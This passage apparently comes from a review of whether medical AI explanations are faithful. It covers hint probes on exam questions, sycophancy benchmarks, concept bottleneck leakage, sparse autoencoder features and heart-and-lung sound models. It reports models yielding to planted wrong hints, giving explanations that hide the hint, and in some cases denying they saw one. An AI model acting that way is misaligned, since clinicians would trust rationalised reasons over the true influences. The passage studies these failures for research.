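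Some answers change even without a hint, since many models vary from one run to the next. If asking again without the hint moves 5 of the 100 answers to the option the hint would have named, about 5 of the 60 changes probably had nothing to do with the hint.

An explanation that denies there was a hint is worse than one that doesn't mention it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some reasoning models have followed a hint in a question while stating that they saw none.

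### Three probes of medical exam answers

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave this test and two others to ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three tests used the same 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The results are medical but involve no images.

#### Removing the evidence

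Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and supported each one with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time in the question with "REDACTED" and asked again. This removes evidence from the question, though the researchers describe it as removing reasoning steps. It therefore tests whether the answer depends on the evidence the explanation cites, but not whether the written reasoning produced the answer.

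Only 10% to 12% of the removals changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues take this as likely evidence of post-hoc rationalisation, but redundant clues in the questions could explain much of it. For example, one question describes a baby with recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together suggest a rare immune disorder. Redacting "recurrent bacterial infections" leaves the other two clues and a later mention of the infections.

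The paper also states that removals helped more often than they harmed. On average, they turned 5% to 11% of right answers wrong and 14% to 31% of wrong answers right. But there were far more right answers to spoil. ChatGPT had 92 right and 8 wrong, so a typical round of removals spoiled about 4.6 answers (5% of 92) and repaired about 2.5 (31% of 8). Accuracy fell for all three models, by 2 percentage points for ChatGPT, 5 for Gemini and 8 for Claude. (The paper's text gives a fall of 1 point for Claude, but its table gives 8, which fits the other figures.)

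#### Moving the right answer

Next, the models received three worked examples in which the right answer was always option B. When the right answer to the test question was a different option, they chose B only 1% to 2% of the time. None of the explanations mentioned the position of the answers, but there was no influence to disclose. The team suggests that newer models may resist this cue better than those Turpin and colleagues tested, or that the exam questions were too easy for it to matter.

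#### Supplying an answer

For the last probe, the researchers added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B." These are the results when the hint was wrong:

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

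Correct hints changed between 9 and 14 answers per model, and no explanation mentioned them, not even those from Claude, which mentioned about half of the wrong hints. A correct hint agrees with the medical evidence, so there may be no contradiction to explain.

The disclosure rates may be underestimates. A program searched the explanations for phrases such as "based on the hint" and excluded those in which a word like "although" came before "hint". An explanation that read "Although the findings suggest A, the hint says B" would apparently have counted as not disclosing the hint. The team found no errors in its spot checks but still treats the rates as lower bounds. The models also had only two to four sentences to explain their answers.

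Following the hint is not very surprising, since the prompt presented it as fact. The explanation doesn't need to mention the hint to a user who has just typed it. Mentioning it matters more when the hint comes from an old note in the patient's record, which the doctor reading the explanation may never have seen.

#### What readers thought of the answers

Separately, five physicians and ten lay readers rated the models' replies to 30 questions from r/AskDocs, a medical forum on Reddit. The physicians gave ChatGPT 4.0 out of 5 for accuracy, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 3.5. The lay readers trusted all three about equally, with scores from 3.8 to 4.0. Their trust clearly correlated with the physicians' accuracy ratings only for Gemini (0.47, compared with 0.12 for Claude and 0.03 for ChatGPT).

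The replies contained no planted hints, and the physicians rated qualities such as accuracy and logical consistency, so their ratings measure plausibility. The physicians rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy, even though it had never disclosed a hint in the other experiment.

#### Influences nobody planted

A planted hint is artificial, and explanations might mention ordinary influences more readily. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) tested this on 30 MedQA questions by comparing how much each concept in a question affected the answer with how much the explanations cited it. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, where higher is more faithful, though with so few questions the plausible range was 0.18 to 0.77. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower. Clinical test results tended to have large effects on the answers, but the explanations didn't cite them consistently.

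### Yielding and staying silent are separate faults

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a pleural effusion, and the request adds, "The referring doctor thinks there is no effusion." A model could reply in four ways:

| | Mentions the doctor's opinion | Doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Resists | "Yes. The referring doctor disagrees, but the angle is blunted." | "Yes, the angle is blunted." |
| Yields | "No, as the referring doctor thinks." | "No, the angle is sharp." |

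Both replies in the bottom row are wrong, but the left one shows where its answer came from, so a radiologist could see that it adds nothing to the referral and ignore it. The right one looks like an independent second opinion.

*EchoBench* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give in to misleading hints about medical images. It paired 2,122 images with multiple-choice questions and added a wrong opinion from a supposed patient, medical student or physician. The sycophancy rate, the share of answers that match this opinion, was 98.8% for LLaVA-Med, 59.2% for GPT-4.1 and 46.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the lowest of the eight commercial models. These models are now old, and newer ones may resist better.

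The rate overstates the effect of the opinion because it includes wrong answers the model would have given anyway. Without an opinion, Claude was wrong on 43.3% of the questions. If each question had three wrong options and Claude's errors were spread evenly, about 14% of its answers would have matched the user's opinion by chance. The team also selected wordings that had led models to agree with the user in early trials, so ordinary users' opinions would probably have less effect.

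Yuan and colleagues conclude that models yield most to authority, but the results for individual models are less consistent, as they were for source labels on edited reasoning. GPT-4o yielded least to an overconfident physician (46.4%) and most to a patient who cited a hospital in a more developed region (69.0%).

EchoBench instructs models to reply with a single letter, so it can't measure whether they disclose hints. A high disclosure rate doesn't show that a model resists hints, so *MedOmni-45°* (2025), another medical benchmark that uses text, scores disclosure and resistance separately. In the exam experiment by Afolabi and colleagues, Claude chose the wrong hinted option in 80% of the replies that mentioned the hint and in 80% of those that didn't.

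### Hints in the picture

Medical images can contain hints too, such as an arrow left by an earlier reader. The two studies in this part compare hints in text with hints in pictures, but neither uses medical images.

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used photographs with two objects marked by coloured boxes and asked which object was closer to the camera. They paired each text cue with a rough visual equivalent. A hint could appear in the question or as writing on the photograph. They could mark one option with asterisks or draw one box with a thicker line. They could also reverse the order of the options or swap the objects' left and right positions.

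Each question came in two versions, with the cue pointing to the right answer in one and to the wrong answer in the other. The difference in accuracy between the two versions measures the cue's influence. GPT-4.1 then sorted the reasoning by whether it openly relied on the cue, mentioned it but dismissed it, or didn't mention it. Only reasoning that openly relied on the cue counted as faithful.

Explanations from models trained with reinforcement learning to reason, such as Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, mentioned cues much more often than those from the other models, whose rate was near zero. But they mentioned picture cues less often than text cues, and almost never mentioned the thickness of a box or the position of an object. They were also more likely to mention relying on a cue when it pointed to the wrong answer, similar to Claude's behaviour on the exam questions.

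Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models report relying on cues that seem reasonable to use. All the models sometimes reported relying on the background when classifying birds as water or land birds, but none reported relying on gender when classifying celebrities' hair colour, although many mentioned gender. If this is right, a model that diagnoses an effusion from the chest drain might be unlikely to report doing so, since a drain is a poor reason for the diagnosis, but this would have to be tested on X-rays.

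The models' reasoning also sometimes contradicted their answers. One model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and further away than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. A sudden reversal like this can be a sign of a hidden influence, but it was less common with picture cues, which the models also disclosed least.

#### More disclosure, more errors

Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, a study from November 2026, tested whether models that mention cues more often also resist them better. In its main comparison, Qwen2.5-VL-7B named the colours of polygons in 50 artificial scenes, all of which it had answered correctly without cues. The researchers added marks to the image that endorsed a wrong answer, then added a text hint for the same answer:

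| Misleading cues | Chose the endorsed wrong answer | Did so without mentioning any cue |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on the image | 44 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Marks and a text hint | 49 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

The disclosure rate rose from 9% (4 of 44) to 88% (43 of 49), while the model made more errors. But 41 of the 49 explanations still didn't mention the marks on the picture. Most of those 41 named only the text hint, so a single disclosure score would have hidden the omission.

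Three of the four open models showed the pattern on polygons, but on recoloured photographs all four made more silent errors as well as more errors overall. The added text also made the misleading suggestion stronger and easier to mention, so the experiment can't show that disclosure itself made the model less resistant to it.

Instructing the model to give its evidence and acknowledge any cues didn't reliably help. On 40 polygon scenes, silent errors fell from six to none, but total errors stayed at 39. On 65 photographs, the error rate rose from 83.1% to 95.4%. A doctor who told a model to report cues might therefore get more honest explanations but not better answers.

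Newer commercial models varied too. A GPT-6 model followed the cues on 19 of 22 questions about artistic style and visual similarity without mentioning them once. A Gemini 3.5 model followed them on 20 of 42 polygon scenes and mentioned a cue every time. The tasks differed, so these results don't show that one model's explanations are more honest than the other's.

### What silence proves

Many researchers count an explanation as unfaithful if the hint changed the answer and the explanation doesn't mention it. This is reasonable because a doctor who reads "yes, because the angle is blunted" could conclude that the angle was enough for a "yes". The angle wasn't enough if the model answered "no" to the same film without the hint.

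Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that this confuses unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. A short text can't list everything that influenced an answer, and the reasons it does give may still be real causes. They tested this mainly on three small models, using general text questions. In every setting, when the hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the explanations didn't mention it. But when they applied Tutek and colleagues' unlearning test to explanations from one Llama model that left out the hint, at least half contained a step that affected the answer.

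Zaman and Srivastava also generated many replies to each question and calculated the chance that at least one reply in a set of a given size would mention the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, this chance with 16 replies was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. They interpret the rise with more replies as a sign of incompleteness. But the chance of at least one mention can't fall as the number of replies grows. A doctor normally reads only one reply, and a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its replies would still reach 89% with 16 of them (1 − 0.87¹⁶).

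#### Reasoning that carries the hint without naming it

Their strongest evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Write *p*(input, reasoning) for the probability of the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = *p*(hint, old reasoning) − *p*(no hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = *p*(no hint, new reasoning) − *p*(no hint, old reasoning)

The old reasoning is what the model wrote without the hint, and the new reasoning is what it wrote when given the hint but didn't mention it. Suppose the probability is 0.10 with the old reasoning and no hint, 0.30 with the old reasoning and the hint, and 0.55 with the new reasoning and no hint. The direct effect is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45, so the hint has most of its effect by changing the reasoning.

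When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so their silent reasoning had some influence on their answers. When the hint was hidden in the question's formatting code and gave the answer away, the direct effect was usually larger. That fits better with post-hoc rationalisation, where the reasoning justifies an answer that is already settled.

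An indirect effect doesn't make the reasoning true. If a hint leads a model to describe a sharp angle as blunted, and the model then answers from that description, the hint has affected the answer through reasoning that misinforms the doctor. The effect may also come from reasoning that simply states the answer. Rahimiakbar and colleagues found that giving a misled model its own earlier answer, with no reasoning, corrected more errors than giving it the full earlier reasoning. With the answer removed, that reasoning corrected almost no errors.

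#### An experiment that could decide

To distinguish an incomplete explanation from a false one, researchers would have to change both the hint and the evidence that the explanation cites. Suppose a film shows a slightly blunted angle. The model answers "no effusion" without a hint. When a hint suggests an effusion, it answers "yes, because the angle is blunted" and doesn't mention the hint. Editing the film to make the angle sharp would separate two possibilities:

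| Angle | Hint | If the answer needs both | If the hint alone is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly blunted | none | no | no |
| Slightly blunted | "effusion" | yes | yes |
| Sharp | "effusion" | no | yes |

If the last answer is "no", the angle was a real cause and the explanation was incomplete. If it is "yes", the angle probably made no difference and the explanation was a rationalisation. Other signs of fluid would also have to be removed, since any of them could keep the answer at "yes".

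Afolabi and colleagues had most of what they needed for a text version of this experiment. They removed cited evidence and planted hints on the same 100 questions, but not at the same time. Their results show that the hints often decided the answers and that explanations from two of the three models never mentioned this influence, which is a serious failure of disclosure whatever the cause. The results don't show whether the medical reasons in those explanations also affected the answers.

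## Clinical concepts inside the model

Researchers who plant a hint can detect only that hint's influence. If they have access to the network, they can instead take the explanation from the numbers the model uses to calculate its answer. They can build a model in which those numbers stand for clinical concepts, or look for such concepts in an existing model.

### Concepts first, then the grade

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a model that grades knee osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joint. It has two stages:

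*ĉ* = *g*(*x*)

*ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*) = *f*(*g*(*x*))

Here *x* is the X-ray, and *g* is an image network that scores ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the space between the bones. The second stage, *f*, is a small network that receives only the ten scores, *ĉ*, and turns them into a grade, *ŷ*, from 0 to 3.

Suppose *f* used only two concepts and a simple rule, grade = 0.6 × narrowing + 0.4 × spurs. If *g* scores the narrowing at 1 and the spurs at 2, the grade is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. A radiologist who thinks the narrowing should be a 2 can change that score, and the grade becomes 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0. Unlike a chain of thought, the concept scores are certain to influence the answer, because the image affects the grade only through them.

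The bottleneck didn't reduce accuracy on knees. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.418 of a grade for the best versions and 0.441 for an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues then simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing predicted concept scores with the recorded ones. Correcting two concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But knees are an unusually favourable case, because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade.

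*Knee-xRAI* (2026) reports the opposite test on a newer system. When the developers withheld the evidence about joint space, the share of grade 4 knees that the system recognised fell from 88% to 0%, and the share of grade 3 knees fell from 76% to 19%, so the grade clearly depends on that concept. A bottleneck ensures that the scores determine the grade, but the scores can still be wrong. Those for bone spurs were much less reliable. At one of the four sites, agreement with the reference labels was 0.67 during development but 0.10 on 75 test images, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

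### When a score carries more than its name

A concept score can also be correct but misleading if it carries information that its name doesn't describe, a problem called leakage. According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), this happens when the first stage passes on probabilities instead of yes-or-no values.

Imagine a bottleneck model for pleural effusion with a single concept, "costophrenic angle blunted":

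| Angle | Chest drain | Score for "blunted" |
|---|---|---|
| Blunted | yes | 0.98 |
| Blunted | no | 0.90 |
| Sharp | yes | 0.10 |
| Sharp | no | 0.02 |

Rounded to yes or no, all four scores are correct. But each score also encodes whether there is a drain, so the second stage could learn to predict "effusion" at 0.98 and 0.10 and "no effusion" at 0.90 and 0.02. It would then rely on the drain, like the model in the earlier example, even though its intermediate concept is perfectly accurate. For a patient with both signs, the doctor would see "blunted: 98%" next to "effusion" and would naturally assume that the angle was the reason.

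Training can encourage leakage. One of the methods that Koh and colleagues tried trains both stages together and minimises

*L* = *L*(grade) + λ Σⱼ *L*(concept *j*)

where λ sets how much the concepts count. If λ is small, the first stage can reduce the total loss by putting anything that helps the grade into the concept scores. With λ at 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the knee grades slightly worse. Correct information shouldn't do that if the scores mean what their names say. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), one of the early critiques of these models, used the same collection of knee X-rays.

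*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a formal definition. A concept leaks information about the task if

*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*)

where *C* is the true concept, *Ĉ* the model's score and *Y* the correct answer. *I*, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Take an extreme version of the table in which the four kinds of film are equally common and the recorded diagnosis always matches the drain. The true state of the angle then carries 0 bits of information about the diagnosis, while the score carries 1 bit, which settles it.

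Leakage is hard to notice because it may not reduce accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests for it by starting with the concepts least related to the answer. If the predicted scores for those concepts predict the answer better than their true values do, the scores must contain extra information.

A low leakage score doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, each trained once, on how much extra information about the answer their concepts carried. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, and a variant that represents each concept with a longer vector scored 0.098. The lowest score, 0.002, came from a design that predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so those concepts don't explain the answer.

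One remedy is to pass on only yes-or-no values, which removes the drain from the table above. Another is to train the second stage on the true concepts, so that it cannot learn a hidden code. On knees, this raised the error slightly, from 0.418 to 0.435, but it gave better grades than the other training methods once all ten concepts had been corrected.

Neither remedy helps if the first stage marks the angle as blunted *because* it detected a drain. Finding this shortcut, which is in the concept itself, requires changing the film. "Faithful by design" is therefore too strong a claim for these models. The design ensures that the answer comes from the concept scores, but it doesn't test how the model gets those scores from the patient's data.

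### Eleven concepts for chest X-rays

Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, applied the idea to 40,083 chest X-rays. Their model, XpertCausal, scores 11 concepts and uses them to estimate the probabilities of five conditions and of no relevant finding. A radiologist specified which concepts go with which conditions, and the model can use only those connections.

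The second stage reverses the usual direction. It starts from how likely each condition is to produce a concept:

*P*(concept) = 1 − (1 − *b*) × Πⱼ (1 − *s*ⱼ)

The product covers the conditions that the patient has, *s*ⱼ is the strength of the connection from condition *j* to the concept, and *b* is the chance that the concept appears when the patient has none of them. Suppose *b* is 0.05 and the connection from effusion to "pleural disease" has strength 0.8. The concept then appears in 1 − 0.95 × 0.2 = 81% of patients with an effusion and 5% of those without one. If 20% of patients have an effusion and no other condition is possible, finding the concept raises the probability of an effusion from 20% to 0.162/(0.162 + 0.040) = 80%.

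XpertCausal had an average AUROC of 0.797. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. The same model scored 0.763 when it learned its own connections, an earlier bottleneck model called XpertXAI scored 0.736, and an ordinary image network scored 0.683.

The comparison also shows that a bottleneck model can still give an unfaithful explanation. XpertXAI explains a diagnosis by listing the two concepts with the highest probabilities, whether or not they affected the diagnosis. XpertCausal lists the two that contributed most to it, which is much closer to what a doctor would want to know. Yet Rafferty and colleagues judge both kinds of explanation by how well they match the concepts in the radiologist's report, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

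XpertCausal has some protection against leakage because its image network learns only the concepts, not the diagnoses. But some of its explanations add little to the diagnosis. For example, the only concept strongly connected to pleural effusion is "pleural disease". The concepts and diagnoses come from the same reports, so the concepts may predict the diagnoses better than they would if different doctors had recorded each.

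### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bottleneck models need a list of concepts and thousands of labelled examples before training starts, so they don't help explain a vision-language model that has already been trained. Such a model's internal activity at each token is a vector of thousands of numbers. A single number often responds to many unrelated things, so labelling each one with a concept doesn't work.

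A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites such a vector as a combination of a few features from a very large set. In its basic form, it calculates

*h* = max(0, *W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*h* + *b*₂

where *x* is the original vector, *h* lists how active each feature is, and *x̂* is the attempt to rebuild *x* from the features. *W*₁, *W*₂, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are numbers that training adjusts to reduce the loss:

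*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ |*h*ᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises activity, so most features stay at zero. Suppose λ is 0.1, two features are active at 2.0 and 1.0, and the squared error is 0.50. The loss is 0.50 + 0.1 × (2.0 + 1.0) = 0.80. Adding a third feature at 0.5 might reduce the error to 0.48, but the loss would rise to 0.48 + 0.1 × (2.0 + 1.0 + 0.5) = 0.83, so training would tend to keep that feature at zero.

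This loss rewards a short and accurate rewriting of the vector, and it includes no term for medicine or for the model's answer. The features may match clinical concepts, but researchers have to test which ones do and whether the model uses them.

#### SAE-Rad

*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) used this method to write radiology reports. The team's system, SAE-Rad, converts the 768 numbers that an image encoder produces for a chest X-ray into 49,152 features, of which about 14 are active on an average X-ray. To name a feature, the team took the ten X-rays that activated it most and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet find what their reports had in common. For a new X-ray, Claude combined the names of the active features into a report.

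SAE-Rad scored 37.2 on a measure of factual accuracy, about the same as the specialised vision-language model CheXagent (36.9) but well below Microsoft's radiology model MAIRA-2 (50.4). Abdulaal and colleagues call their approach "verifiably faithful" to the image encoder. That holds for part of the system, since Claude received nothing about the film except the names of its active features. But the names come from reports, and reports mention things that tend to occur together, so a feature that responds to chest drains could easily be named "pleural effusion".

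The team tested two features, one for an enlarged heart and one for a pacemaker, by turning them up and down and having an image generator draw the result. The heart and the pacemaker changed as expected. This is good evidence that those two features are named correctly, but the team did not test the tens of thousands of others this way.

### Sixteen thousand features in MAIRA-2

SAE-Rad explains an image encoder. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) instead examines MAIRA-2 itself, which writes the findings section of a report from chest X-rays and clinical text. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on activity in the middle layer of MAIRA-2's language model, at 34.7 million token positions. Their autoencoder rebuilds each vector several times, using larger and larger groups of features,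 and adds up the errors. Instead of using the activity penalty, it keeps only the strongest features, an average of 256 per token.

This produced 16,384 features, and GPT-4o labelled nearly all of them:

1. It received 50 passages for each feature. The feature was strongly active in half of them and inactive in the rest.
2. It wrote a short label for whatever set the active passages apart.
3. In a separate request, it received the label and a new passage and predicted whether the feature would be active. The team repeated this for up to 200 passages per feature.

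The detection score (F1) combines the share of predicted activations that were real with the share of real activations that GPT-4o predicted. Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, while about 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5, which Bouzid and colleagues treat as the level of random guessing. That threshold may be too low. Predicting "active" every time would score 0.67 on a balanced set, so a label that scores 0.6 may be useless. Some of the failures may come from the labelling rather than from MAIRA-2. The team also reports that it accidentally reversed the order of the feature groups, which slightly reduced the number of clear features.

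The best labels are specific, such as chest tube placement or removal, scoliosis, surgical clips, and the use of the word "however". One of them, "Blunting of costophrenic angles suggesting pleural effusion", scored 0.86.

The MAIRA-2 feature may respond to the word "blunting" in a partly written report rather than to blunted angles on the film. The evidence does not rule this out, because GPT-4o received only text, with a placeholder for the image, and the team kept only the last of the 1,369 token positions for each X-ray.

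#### Turning features up and down

To test the labels, Bouzid and colleagues changed the model's activity as it wrote. They added a multiple of the feature's direction, *d*, to the vector at every token:

*x*(new) = *x* + α*d*

They used α = 10 to turn a feature up and α = −10 to turn it down. They chose 67 features that seemed likely to work and tried each on 7,906 cases. These are examples from single reports:

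| Label of the feature | Direction | What changed in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusions | up | "No pleural effusion" became a small left effusion, and a possible infection became more likely a partial lung collapse |
| Clear lungs | up | A new opacity, possibly pneumonia, disappeared |
| Findings reported by telephone | up | No telephone call appeared, but a pneumothorax and a left effusion did |
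| Atelectasis | down | The atelectasis disappeared, along with an effusion and its drain |
| Pacemaker | down | The pacemaker stayed, but calcification in the aorta disappeared |

GPT-4o judged whether each report had changed in line with the label, in other ways, or both. No feature produced purely intended changes in more than 11.3% of reports. Turning up the effusion feature changed both the effusion and something else in 27.4% of reports. For several features, more than half the reports changed in unintended ways, with almost no intended effect. About 35% of reports didn't change at all.

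The results somewhat understate how well the method works, because a feature for effusions can't add much to a report that already describes effusions on both sides. But the team had searched for features that would work well, so a random sample would probably do worse. Successful steering also isn't necessarily desirable. The report that lost its mention of possible pneumonia got full marks because the change fitted the label "clear lungs".

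### Why a label is only a hypothesis

The label about telephone calls had a detection score of 0.86, yet turning the feature up didn't add telephone calls to reports. A detection score measures how well a label predicts when a feature is active, not what the feature does to the output. Gurram's probes on erased lesions led to a similar conclusion, that a model can represent something it hardly uses when it answers.

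A label can also describe something that usually occurs alongside what activates the feature. The best-scoring feature that *MedSAE* (2025) found in another chest X-ray model has a label that combines three different findings: severe fluid in the lungs, trapped air and air under the skin. The feature might respond to one of them, or to something else that very ill patients have in common. *MedSAE* calls for medical experts to check its labels.

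In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) label features in general-purpose models by intervening on them. They give a vision-language model an empty image, turn up one feature in its visual encoder, and ask the model to describe what it sees. Combining this with the usual examples produced the best labels. But turning up a feature shows only that it *can* affect the output. To find out whether it normally does, researchers have to switch it off when it is naturally active.

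Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, did this with three radiology models. They first picked about 500 features whose activity differed most between good and bad reports. They then set each one to zero on 100 X-rays and counted the errors in the new reports, using a language model trained for that purpose:

Δ = average errors with the feature off − average errors with it on

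If switching off a feature lowers the average number of false findings from 0.80 to 0.74, Δ is −0.06 and the feature seems to cause errors. The final system switches off such features and doubles those with the opposite effect. On new X-rays from the same collection, a combined score for report quality rose by between 5.4% and 17.0% relative to each model's starting score.

With about 500 candidates and 100 X-rays, some features must have looked useful by chance, but the improvement on new X-rays suggests that many of the effects were real. Unlike in the work on MAIRA-2, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues chose features by their measured effects, so they didn't need any label to be true. A doctor therefore can't tell from the better reports what the features mean.

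A correctly labelled feature can also fail such a test. MAIRA-2 has two features for atelectasis and at least two for a raised diaphragm, so if researchers switch off one, another may still have the same effect. They have to test the likely duplicates together, as with redundant evidence on a film.

### Checking a written explanation against the features

No published study appears to have compared the features inside a medical model with the explanation it writes. *PSF-Med* (2026) comes fairly close. It uses a sparse autoencoder on MedGemma to investigate why the model's answers flip when someone rewords the question, but it does not examine the reasons the model gives for those answers.

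MAIRA-2's features show what a comparison might look like, since they include one for blunted angles and one for chest tubes. MAIRA-2 itself lists findings without justifying them, so the test would need a model that also gives reasons. Suppose such a model receives a film that shows both signs and writes "yes, pleural effusion, because the costophrenic angle is blunted". Researchers could switch off each feature in turn and measure the probability of "yes":

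| Feature switched off | If the angle produced the answer | If the drain produced the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blunted angle | falls | stays about the same |
| Chest tube | stays about the same | falls |

They would first have to check both labels against edited films, because a feature for blunted angles should become inactive when someone redraws the angle as sharp. They would also have to measure the answer before the model writes its reason. Once the word "blunted" is in the text, the feature could be active because of the word alone, and switching it off would no longer test anything about the film.

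## Explanations of heart, lung and voice recordings

Some AI models answer questions about recordings of the heart, lungs and voice. There is much less evidence about their explanations than about those of models that read images. Researchers have run only simple checks on the main models for heart and lung sounds, and these checks tested the models' answers rather than the reasons given for them.

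### From sound to vectors

Most models first turn a recording into a spectrogram, a picture with time along the bottom, frequency (pitch) up the side and brightness for loudness. Saky, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Multi-Modal Deep Learning for Automatic Detection of Lung Diseases*, use fairly typical settings:

1. They keep 4 seconds of sound at 16,000 measurements per second, or 64,000 numbers.
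2. A program takes the first 1,024 numbers (64 milliseconds) and calculates how strong each frequency is.
3. It moves forward by 256 numbers (16 milliseconds) and repeats the calculation, which gives about 250 columns.
4. It groups the frequencies into 128 bands and converts the loudness to decibels.

An image network can then process the grid much like a photograph.

A model can also learn audio tokens directly from the sound wave. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Level Multimodal Question Answering from Multi-Site Auscultation Recordings*, cut the wave into 40-millisecond pieces and turn each into a vector, so a 30-second recording becomes 750 tokens. Their model answered 93.5% of yes-or-no questions correctly, whether it used these tokens or spectrograms.

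### What a doctor would want named

A crackle is a brief popping sound in the lungs, a wheeze is a longer whistling sound, and a murmur is a whooshing sound between the normal sounds of the heartbeat. Duration and timing also matter. Fine crackles last less than 5 milliseconds and coarse ones more than 10, and a murmur that occurs while the heart contracts suggests different problems than one that occurs while it relaxes. A useful explanation would identify the sound, when it occurs in the breath or heartbeat, and where on the chest it was loudest.

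A highlighted patch of a spectrogram gives only a time and a range of frequencies. A radiologist can look at a highlighted region of an X-ray and check whether the sign is there, but a doctor checking a spectrogram has to listen to that moment of the recording, when breathing, the heartbeat and the rubbing of the stethoscope may all overlap. The spectrogram can also blur short sounds. With a 64-millisecond window, fine and coarse crackles both appear as streaks of about the same width, so a heatmap over the streak wouldn't show the doctor which kind it was.

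### StethoLM

*StethoLM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced an audio-language model that explains heart and lung sounds in words. The researchers collected 16,125 recordings from 11 public datasets, about 55 hours in total, and paired them with 77,027 instructions and responses. They trained the model on seven of the datasets and used the other four only for testing.

The model processes up to ten seconds of sound. An audio encoder extracts features, and a connector reduces them to just four audio tokens. The language model, MedGemma-4B, takes in these tokens with the instruction and writes a reply. These are the results on the seven kinds of task:

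| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Decide whether a sound is normal | 66.4% |
| Identify a sound or disease | 47.9% |
| Explain a diagnosis | 44.1% |
| Compare two recordings | 40.5% |
| Interpret a sound from a given place on the chest | 36.8% |
| Write a short report | 36.2% |
| List possible diagnoses | 30.6% |

Overall accuracy was 47.8%, about twice that of the best general-purpose model in the comparison, but it fell to 25.2% on the four outside datasets. GPT-5 judged whether each reply agreed with the reference response. Scores depend on which model is the judge: on a sample of 200 reports, GPT-5-mini accepted 32.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 56.5%.

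#### Reasons written from labels

Language models such as GPT-4o wrote the reference responses from labels, including the diagnosis and the place on the chest, without access to the recordings. For comparisons, the published prompt contains only two diagnoses and a request for the differences in sound. The language model therefore has to infer the sounds from the disease, the reverse of what a doctor does. A model trained to imitate these responses may learn to name the sounds that usually accompany a diagnosis, whether or not the recording contains them.

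One of the researchers, who has clinical training, checked 70 of the pairs and judged 56 accurate. Of the rest, two mentioned sounds that weren't in the labels, 11 added other unsupported details, and one contradicted the labels. The count of two may be too low. In one published example, the response changed the label "crackles" to "coarse crackles", but the reviewer classed this only as added medical explanation.

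StethoLM receives at most ten seconds of a recording, but heart recordings in one of the training datasets average 23 seconds. The sound that a response describes may therefore be in the part that the model never received.

StethoLM's own explanations are short. It called one lung sound abnormal and added, "The presence of adventitious sounds suggests a respiratory pathology." Adventitious sounds are abnormal extra sounds, so this reason mostly restates the answer. It also comes after the answer and so can't have influenced it. When asked to explain a diagnosis of asthma, the model replied that wheezing indicates asthma, which it could have written from the instruction alone. It also reported wheezing on the out-breath in a recording of a sniffle. Sniffles were largely absent from its training data, and wheezes were common.

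#### Why attention isn't enough

Wang and colleagues say a map of attention weights confirms that StethoLM actively processes the sound while it writes. The map covers one attention head in one layer and shows substantial weight from the words of the reply to the four audio tokens.

An attention head adds up the values of the tokens, each multiplied by its weight:

output = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ

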